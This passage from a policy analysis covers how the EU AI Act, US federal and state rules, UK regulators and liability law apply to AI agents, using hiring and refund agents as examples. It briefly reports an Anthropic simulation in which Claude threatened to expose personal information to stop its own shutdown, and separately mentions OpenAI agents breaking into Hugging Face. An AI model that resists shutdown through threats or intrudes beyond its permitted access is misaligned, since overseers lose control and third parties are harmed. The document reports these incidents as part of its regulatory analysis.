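Suppose a builder sells an agent that screens job applicants. The table shows its main duties, with an example of each.

| Requirement | What the provider does | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable | Tests whether the agent rejects more applicants with foreign names |
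| Data | Checks that training and test data are relevant and representative | Includes applicants with career breaks |
| Documentation and logs | Records the design, tests and limits; makes the system log events automatically | Keeps a record of what the agent read before each rejection |
| Instructions for the deployer | Explains what the system can and cannot do | Warns that nobody has tested it on senior posts |
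| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Shows the recruiter the reasons for each score |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieves an appropriate level and declares the accuracy figures | Reports how many suitable applicants the agent wrongly rejects |

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy level. If 400 suitable people apply to a retailer each year, an agent that wrongly rejects 1% of them turns away four, and one that wrongly rejects 5% turns away 20. The provider decides which error rate is acceptable, although the applicants bear much of the harm.

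The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. Small companies can use simpler versions of these procedures and of the technical documentation.

The next step is the conformity assessment. For almost every purpose in Annex III, the provider does this itself by checking its own procedures and documents against the Act. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. The builder of a hiring agent therefore assesses its own product, much as a model developer does. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

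For an agent in a regulated product, such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body. Under the amendment, including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If product law exempts manufacturers that follow official standards from using one, a manufacturer qualifies for the exemption only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements.

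Those official standards, called harmonised standards, can make the self-assessment more consistent. Under the Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one AI standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated that month. A quality management standard can help a builder organise its tests, but it does not specify how accurate a hiring agent must be.

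Gardhouse and colleagues worry that companies will weaken the standards they help to write. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Gardhouse and colleagues state that following the Code of Practice also brings a presumption of compliance, but the amendment's explanatory text rules this out.

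Before selling the hiring agent, the provider must register itself and the agent in an EU database. A provider that relies on the exception for systems without significant risk must also register, though the amendment reduced the details it has to give. It must document its reasoning too, and authorities can request that document. These registrations give authorities a list of borderline cases to inspect. Builders that decide their agent has no listed purpose do not register, so the database will not help authorities find those that decided wrongly.

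### What the deployer must do

If the retailer buys the hiring agent, it has its own duties, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text on EUR-Lex. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and tell applicants that it is using the agent. Before using the agent on its own staff, for example to decide promotions, it must inform them and their representatives.

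Once the agent is running, the retailer must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider and the national authority.

Some deployers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment describes:

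- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the national authority. A town council would have to do this for a hiring agent, but an ordinary retailer would not, even though its rejection may harm an applicant just as badly. The retailer may still need to assess the risks to applicants' personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

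### What already applies

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce them.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight uses of AI; support for staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; fines for model developers |
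| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. These bans also apply to agents, so a retailer could not let its hiring agent judge its employees' emotions from their voices.

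High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, and the provider can keep selling new copies. This gives providers a reason to release hiring agents before December 2027. The advantage may not last, because a provider will probably want to replace the model within a year or two, though it is unclear whether a new model always counts as a significant change. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, systems for public authorities must meet the duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

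### When the retailer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act transfers the provider's duties to another company in three situations:

1. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A contract can allocate the duties differently only in the first situation.

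Suppose in January 2028 the retailer decides to use its refund agent to screen 2,000 job applications a year. It writes new instructions, connects the agent to its applicant records and lets it reject people. The refund agent was probably not high-risk, but the hiring version is, so the retailer replaces the software company as the provider of the hiring version. The retailer then has to meet all the requirements in the earlier table, assess conformity and register the agent, in addition to its duties as deployer.

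The retailer chose the new purpose, so it makes sense for it to bear the main responsibility. But it knows little about how the agent works. The amended Article 25 therefore requires the software company to cooperate and hand over:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- the agent's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing

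This information could prevent harm. If the software company knows that the agent gives in to persistent customers, the retailer should check whether applicants can persuade it to give them a better score. If the agent wrongly refuses refund claims in poor English, it may also reject good applicants whose English is poor.

As an exception, the software company does not have to cooperate if it has made clear that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The retailer would still become the provider, but it would have no right to the information under this rule. The table combines this exception with the Commission's draft guidelines.

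| How the software company presents the agent | Provider of the hiring version | What the software company owes the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| For refunds, without mentioning high-risk uses | Retailer | Documentation, known failures and test access |
| For refunds, with a clear ban on high-risk uses | Retailer | Nothing under this rule |
| For all office work, with hiring as an example and a disclaimer in the terms | Software company | Instructions for use and a system that complies with the Act |

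The second case is likely to be common, because a single clear sentence saves the software company work. The exception is partly fair, since a company that sells an agent for refunds should not have to prepare documents for a use it has forbidden. But sharing a list of known failures takes it very little work, and the missing information harms applicants, who had no say in the matter. A narrower exception could excuse the software company from extra technical work but still require it to disclose known failures.

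The retailer might be able to get the information another way. Under a separate paragraph of Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or other component, and the agreement must specify the information, access and help the provider needs. This duty would cover the model developer and the supplier of the applicant database, but not suppliers of free open-source tools. It also covers suppliers of whole AI systems, which seems to include the software company. It is unclear from the text whether the exception overrides this duty, but the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could clarify this.

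Article 25 still lets suppliers protect their trade secrets, and it does not apply to AI agents used for hiring until 2 December 2027. Until then, a retailer that wants to know about an agent's failures has to ask for that information in its contract.

Even with full cooperation, the retailer should probably not convert the agent. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each of 2,000 applications at €30 an hour, screening by hand costs €5,000 a year. Meeting the provider's duties would almost certainly cost more. A company that sells a hiring agent to 1,000 retailers can spread the cost across them, so it is likely to be the least-cost avoider. Article 25 gives the retailer a good reason to buy from such a company instead.

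### Categories that do not fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. These assumptions work for a single-purpose credit-scoring model but less well for an agent that encounters new tools, data and instructions after release.

The refund agent supports this criticism. It can pay out large sums and reveal private addresses, yet it is exempt from the high-risk duties, all of which apply to a simple program that ranks CVs and cannot take any action. The Act classifies systems by how much their decisions matter to the people affected. This is a reasonable way to protect applicants and borrowers, but a poor guide to the damage an agent can do through its tools.

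Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that accuracy is a good measure of an agent's performance. Testers can compare an image recognition system's answers with correct labels. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single answer is correct.

An agent can also reach its goal by unacceptable means. In an Anthropic simulation, Claude read in company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It had understood its assigned goal, so an accuracy test could have missed the problem.

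This is a serious objection to using accuracy alone, but the Act also requires risk management and robustness. A provider can list actions that the agent must never take, such as threatening people or opening unrelated records, and count how often it takes them in tests. These tests do not require agreement on the best way to allocate housing. But the Act does not specify how many of them are enough.

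Human oversight is harder to reconcile with agents, because companies buy them so that people don't have to supervise every step. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems that work largely on their own. For the hiring agent, a recruiter could review every rejection and let the agent send interview invitations without review. This would keep a person involved where a mistake harms an applicant most, but the company would save less.

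### Who enforces the duties

Enforcement is also divided. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, agents built on a model from the same company or group, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, such as AI in regulated products. National authorities supervise most other agents and deployers.

The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI provides both the model and the agent. For the refund agent, it would supervise only the model developer, and national authorities would supervise the software company and the retailer. If the hiring version rejected people unfairly, the AI Office and the national authorities might disagree about whether the fault lay in the model, the agent or the retailer's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues expect such divisions to slow enforcement. They also argue that rules that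 rely on providers sharing information do not solve the many-hands problem, and the exception in Article 25 supports this argument.

If a national authority suspects that an agent supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to announce whether it will. An agent that screens 2,000 applications a year would process about 670 in that time.

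The AI Office can inspect company premises, order access to a system and impose fines. Most breaches by providers and deployers can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. People who believe a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

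These fines may not worry a small builder much. A builder with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. If authorities caught one breach in ten, its expected fine would be at most €6,000, so it would save money by skipping a €20,000 conformity assessment. A large company could lose more. Authorities can also order an agent off the market, which might cost the small builder more than the fine.

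Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising agents takes expertise and money that governments are struggling to provide. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Office can now supervise more kinds of agent, so it needs more staff to scrutinize them as closely as before.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These are two of the best-known developers, so this is little evidence of how well national authorities will supervise thousands of builders and deployers. The high-risk duties those authorities will enforce have not started yet.

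### Agents that change after approval

A conformity assessment describes an agent at one moment, but an agent with memory can change as it works. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift. The hiring agent might store notes on past decisions and gradually start to prefer applicants from a few universities, even though nobody has changed its model or instructions.

A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes that the provider assessed and documented in advance do not count. It is hard to tell when a system's drift goes beyond what the provider planned.

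Suppose the provider found that the hiring agent wrongly rejected 5% of suitable applicants, and planned for this rate to rise to no more than 6%. A year later it is 9%. Reliably detecting the rise from 5% to 9% takes about 640 test applications from suitable people at each date, more than the 400 suitable applications the retailer receives in a year. If the provider has kept every version of the agent's memory, it can rerun the same applications on each version to find when the problem began. Without those records, it may notice the change but be unable to explain it or show that the original assessment still applies.

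Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if changes in their behaviour cannot be traced. They were writing in April 2026, when most of the relevant standards were still drafts. Their conclusion does not rule out all high-risk agents, since a provider can fix the model version, save each change to the agent's memory or, in hiring, start the agent afresh for every applicant. Starting afresh loses little in that case, because one applicant's file should not influence the decision on another.

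If the rule keeps untraceable agents out of hiring and credit decisions, that seems a strength of the Act. The rule may cause more trouble for agents that need a long memory to be useful, such as one that supports a student over several years.

Drift also makes Article 25 harder to apply. If the agent changes because of what it learned from the retailer's applicants, it is unclear whether the retailer has modified the system and become its provider, since the builder designed the memory and the retailer supplied its contents. It would be fairer to hold the builder responsible for changes that its design makes foreseeable, and the retailer responsible if it ignores the instructions or turns off the safeguards.

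### The defence of the Act's design

Supporters of the Act can reply that special rules for agents would soon be out of date. The broad definition of an AI system already covers agents, and a company cannot avoid its duties by calling its product something else. The details can go into standards, which are easier to revise than a law. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and its ability to adapt.

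Limiting the strictest duties to certain purposes also keeps costs down. The refund agent mainly puts the retailer's own money at risk, and if compliance cost €50,000, it would take up most of the agent's €60,000 annual fee. Other laws cover some of the remaining harms. For example, the GDPR applies to the leaked address, and the EU's Product Liability Directive covers compensation for certain kinds of damage.

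The division of roles also has advantages. The Act places duties on model developers as well as builders, which partly avoids a problem shown in the formal models, where weak rules aimed only at builders can backfire. Article 25 makes a company responsible when it chooses a riskier purpose, and the amended version at least takes account of that company's need for help from the original provider.

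The Commission must review the list of high-risk purposes every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment and education. This only partly addresses the problem of agents with powerful tools. Agents that handle refunds or ordinary software development fall outside those areas, so adding them would require new legislation.

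A modest new requirement could close much of this gap without classifying every agent as high-risk. The EU could require a documented test, and a named person to accept the remaining risk, for any agent that can take costly or irreversible actions without human approval. The builder of the refund agent could avoid most of the expense of complying by setting a low payment limit and removing access to customer records the agent does not need.

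## Pre-release review in the United States and regulators' positions in the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law like the EU's. The US federal government reviews some of the most capable models before release, under an arrangement it calls voluntary, and several states have passed narrower laws. British regulators apply existing consumer, data protection and financial rules, mostly to companies that use agents. In both countries, agent builders get less attention than model developers or deployers.

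### The federal framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The order sets out three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its ability to attack computer systems. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
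2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days are those before a model's release to trusted partners, which could come well before its public release. Some law firms, including King & Spalding, instead describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still be within the order's terms.

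The order deals only with cybersecurity. The NSA's tests might show that a model could break into a retailer's payment system, but not that customers could talk it into giving refunds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as part of a wider shift in the focus of federal policy from whether models behave in line with human values to security threats such as cyber attacks.

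The government already had some access to new models. In 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and the agreements give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency, so an agent builder could not use the results to choose a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the new reviews may build on CAISI's evaluations.

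The benefit to a developer of taking part is less clear. A free test by experts with classified knowledge is useful, but it also gives the government a reason to object to the release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that this has raised doubts about whether a voluntary framework will work.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. But everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality. The models became available again on 1 July.

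OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in June. On 26 June, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was hardly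 voluntary.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and says the order sets up an "involuntary" licensing regime.

The order expressly denies this, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because oversight would harm free speech and innovation. Before the export controls, many observers believed the denial. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration had little interest in regulating AI.

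An article in Just Security, a legal journal, adds that the administration could not lawfully require permits unless a statute authorised it, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the government kept Fable from the public without a permit scheme. It used export controls in one case and a request in the other. The table compares these events with ordinary licensing, such as the British authorisation of self-driving vehicles.

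| Feature | Ordinary licensing | The United States in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A company needs it before it can sell | Anthropic lost permission after release; OpenAI waited for clearance |
| Criteria | Public rules | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| Time limit | The authority has to decide by a set date | 12 days from OpenAI's limited preview to its reported clearance, with no public deadline |
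| Appeal | The company can challenge a refusal | No appeal procedure in the order |

"Licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated these two companies, although they had fewer protections than a licensing law would normally give them. The evidence that this is a lasting system is weaker, because there were only two cases, both in one summer. The administration was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute mattered more than the danger of the model. If so, the case is little evidence of how the government would treat a company it was on good terms with.

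Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would keep the main benefit of the June intervention and let outsiders judge whether a restriction concerned safety or politics.

The withdrawal also affected companies further down the supply chain. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that government reviews could delay access for companies that depend on these models. A sudden withdrawal is worse than a delay. A refund agent built on Fable would have stopped for 19 days, and the retailer would have received about 2,600 requests in that time. The builder could have switched models, but the retailer's 22-day supervised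 trial of the new version would have outlasted the interruption. A builder can reduce this risk by testing a second model in advance, and a retailer can do so by keeping enough clerks to handle urgent claims.

### What the government has not published

The administration finished the framework around the start of August and did not release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects:

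- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

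If the cyber tests were public, a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they apply much less to the review procedure. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and what happens when a developer disagrees, without revealing how to attack anything.

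Conner lists other gaps in the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the biggest developers have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer could train a model for months without knowing whether it will need a review.

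### Whether a government review relieves the developer

The order does not give developers immunity, a legal defence or a certificate of approval for taking part, so the review leaves their formal responsibility unchanged. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. If the NSA misses a weakness and an attacker then uses it, the victim cannot rely on the order to bring a claim against the government.

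The government takes on some responsibility if responsibility depends on knowledge and control, because it may learn of a weakness that nobody else can see and it helps choose who gets the model early. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention agent builders or deployers. A retailer that deploys an agent may therefore know only that the government raised no objection, which is much less useful than a list of the faults the government found.

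A review could also make the developer less careful. Suppose a developer's own tests find 80% of the serious cyber weaknesses in its models, and government testers find half of the rest. Then 10% get through instead of 20%. But if the developer relies on the government and tests less, so that it finds only 60%, the share that gets through returns to 20%. The government would have spent money without making the models any safer. The government could guard against this by asking for the developer's own results first and refusing to test a model that the developer had barely examined.

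In July, two days after the reported clearance of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A review of GPT-5.6 for public release would not have covered either the unreleased research model that did most of the damage or the isolation of OpenAI's test systems. Only OpenAI, or assessors working inside it, could have checked those.

### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for the most capable models. The main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer of that size must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and uses outside assessors. By the time it releases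 a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

SB 53 holds developers to their own published frameworks. It does not require state approval of a model or set a limit on its risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than the roughly $1.4 million that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day. The law probably relies more on publicity and on protecting employees who report dangers than on fines.

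New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's SB 53, with similar thresholds and a requirement that developers publish a framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The RAISE Act also sets up an office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

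The bill New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed this rule. In both states, a developer may therefore release a dangerous model if it follows its own framework and describes the danger honestly. The rule would have been hard to apply because there is no agreed definition of unreasonable risk, but it was the only one in either law that could have stopped a release directly.

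There are sensible reasons to regulate by size. A few large companies train the most capable models, and the state can easily identify them. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.4% of a company's annual revenue when that revenue is $500 million, but 20% when it is $10 million. The threshold keeps small developers in business and leaves regulators with only a few reports to read.

However, size is a poor measure of the risk from a particular agent. The thresholds leave out:

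- companies that build agents on other developers' models, however much those agents can do
- deployers, which set the permissions and payment limits
- smaller developers, even when better training methods let them match an older frontier model with less computing power

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the laws further. In California, it covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways, such as a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer would probably not have to mention that its model gives in to persuasive customers.

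### Colorado's rules for decisions

Colorado, like the EU, chose to regulate AI according to how it is used. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess a system's effects in advance. The state postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

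The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, for example on jobs, loans and housing. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable decision, and let the person affected correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law would cover a hiring agent but probably not the refund agent.

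Under Colorado's law, the developer will often be the company that built the hiring agent, because it made the system that influences the decision. The law therefore covers agent builders, including small ones, that the California and New York laws don't. But the replacement law dropped the assessments that deployers would have carried out before launch, and a right to a human review helps only people who use it. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects 20 of 400 suitable applicants and five of them ask for a review, the other 15 still lose their chance, whereas a test before launch could have protected all 20.

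American deployers must also obey older laws. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether an employee or an AI agent carried them out.

### British regulators and the deployer

The UK relies mainly on existing law. Four regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator ICO, and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers.

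The regulators had already rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy reduces a company's responsibility. According to Digital Watch's summary in *The future of agentic AI*, "my agent did it" is no defence under their March 2026 paper. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, repeated the point in October, saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

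The March paper also suggests that model developers provide monitoring and emergency controls, agent builders adapt these to the setting, and deployers supervise the agent in operation. This division of work is close to the one Reed and colleagues propose, but it does not change who answers to the regulator. If the builder of the refund agent forgets to include an emergency stop, the retailer still has to comply with consumer law.

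The CMA's guidance is the most specific for retailers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the CMA expects traders to have people regularly review how their agents perform, including how they handle refunds and complaints. If an agent breaks the rules, the trader has to correct it promptly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. The DRCF's March paper gives the example of a user who cannot easily contest an agent's refusal to pay a refund, and warns that this lack of transparency may put the deployer in breach of consumer, contract and data protection law.

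These rules help with a fault that the retailer has little financial reason to fix. If the agent wrongly refuses 500 claims of €40, the retailer keeps €20,000. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A 1% chance of a €3 million fine costs the retailer €30,000 on average, which is enough to make it look for wrongful refusals. But the incentive depends on the chance of getting caught, and each customer sees only one refusal.

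Personal agents change the supply chain because no organisation with a testing team stands between the user and the supplier. If a shopper's own agent submits a refund claim to a retailer's agent, the company that supplies the shopper's agent is in effect both builder and deployer, and the shopper cannot reasonably be expected to test it. The four regulators want such companies to talk to them before launch. The DRCF (2026) set out what it expects from these companies in a letter to ministers. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes its complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Unlike the US government in June, the regulators have not held back a model to get these conversations.

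Loosemore also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A wrongly completed benefits claim can do more damage than a wrongly refused refund, and consumer regulators are not mainly responsible for preventing it.

The ICO has looked at developers as well as deployers. After the summer's incidents, it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about their tests of agents. Ten of the largest developers have made or promised changes to how they protect personal data. Neely notes that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The ICO also acknowledges that current ways of training models are technically difficult to reconcile with data protection law, so saying that existing law applies does not guarantee that companies can follow it.

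### Named managers in finance

British financial regulation goes further by holding individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank or insurer must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority must approve each appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

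The FCA confirmed in November 2026 that this applies to agents. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to decide claims for disputed card payments. The manager responsible for payments could lose her career if the agent fails badly, so before launch she has good reason to ask for test results, a payment limit and a written account of the remaining risk. She needs to be able to show later that her decision was reasonable, but she does not have to guarantee that the agent never fails. Her responsibility fills a gap in IMDA's framework, which does not specify who should accept the remaining risk.

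The regime has weaknesses when applied to agents. A manager can examine only what the suppliers disclose, and the regime usually doesn't cover the model developer. The regime may also encourage managers to collect paperwork that protects them personally without making the agent safer. A regulator can discourage this by asking what managers changed or refused because of the evidence they collected.

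### The gap that the Mills Review sees

In January 2026 the FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published his report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. He expects firms and consumers to delegate more decisions to AI systems that start transactions and carry them out within agreed limits.

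Mills considers the existing rules broadly sound. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) explain in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the gap is in supervision, which examines one firm at a time. When many firms depend on the same AI, a risk can build up across the system without appearing in any one firm.

Insurers face the same problem when the agents they cover share a model. If ten banks' payments agents run on one model, a single fault could stop all ten agents on the same day, even if the senior manager at each bank had taken every reasonable step. Only someone who knows which model each bank uses can identify this risk.

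The review's seven recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models, adapting the rules to it, and using AI agents in the FCA's own supervision. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the senior managers regime to remain unchanged, with more explanation of how it applies to autonomous AI. The FCA also plans to review its perimeter (the boundary of the activities it regulates) within three to six months. Because that review may determine whether the FCA can supervise developers and builders directly, it could matter more to them than new guidance for banks.

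The UK Treasury can already designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which gives regulators powers over the services it provides to financial firms. A large model developer might qualify if enough banks came to depend on it, but the builder of a small specialised agent probably would not.

### What each approach requires before launch

The table compares the duties that apply before anyone is exposed to an agent.

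| Approach | Model developer | Agent builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Can offer the government up to 30 days' access | None | None |
| California and New York | If large, publishes a risk framework and reports on its models | None | None |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Documents the system if it supplies one for important decisions | The same | Prepares notices, explanations and human reviews |
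| UK consumer and data protection law | Protects any personal data it uses | The same | Makes sure that the agent's conduct will be lawful |
| UK financial regulation | Usually none | Usually none | Has a named senior manager take reasonable steps |

A British retailer has more reason than an American one to test its refund agent, but neither country's rules specify what to test. The American rules produce some evidence about models, but the government keeps the most detailed part. The developer's Californian report may be the best public document for a British bank manager who wants to know about a model's weaknesses. It will describe the danger of catastrophic cyber attacks, but probably not what the model does when a payment confirmation arrives late.

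The agent builder is best placed to find that fault, but only Colorado specifically requires it to pass on what it knows, and only for a limited set of decisions. Elsewhere the deployer has to obtain the information through its contract. A small retailer can rarely negotiate its contract, but it is still fully legally responsible for what its agent does.

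## Liability law and its effect on care before release

People harmed by an agent may be able to sue the retailer, the builder or the model developer for compensation. A company that expects to lose such a case has a reason to spend money on safety before launch. The amount it expects to pay is roughly

chance of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × compensation

The chance that a victim finds out, sues and wins is often small. Suppose the retailer's refund agent reveals 100 customers' addresses a year and each leak does €200 of harm, or €20,000 in total. If one victim in 50 finds out, sues and wins, the retailer pays €400 a year, so it saves money by skipping a €5,000 fix. If a group claim for all 100 victims had a 50% chance of success, the retailer would expect to pay €10,000 and should buy the fix. Liability does even less to prevent wrongful refusals, because a retailer that loses in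 court mostly pays the refund it already owed.

The table compares the main legal routes to compensation.

| Route | Possible defendants | What the claimant must prove | Effect of tests before release | Effect of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any company that owed the claimant a duty of care | Carelessness that caused the harm | Good tests help the defendant; a known fault left in place hurts it | Can reduce what the defendant pays |
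| EU product liability | Mainly the makers of the product and its components | A defect that caused the harm | Careful testing does not excuse a defect | Cannot make an unsafe product safe |
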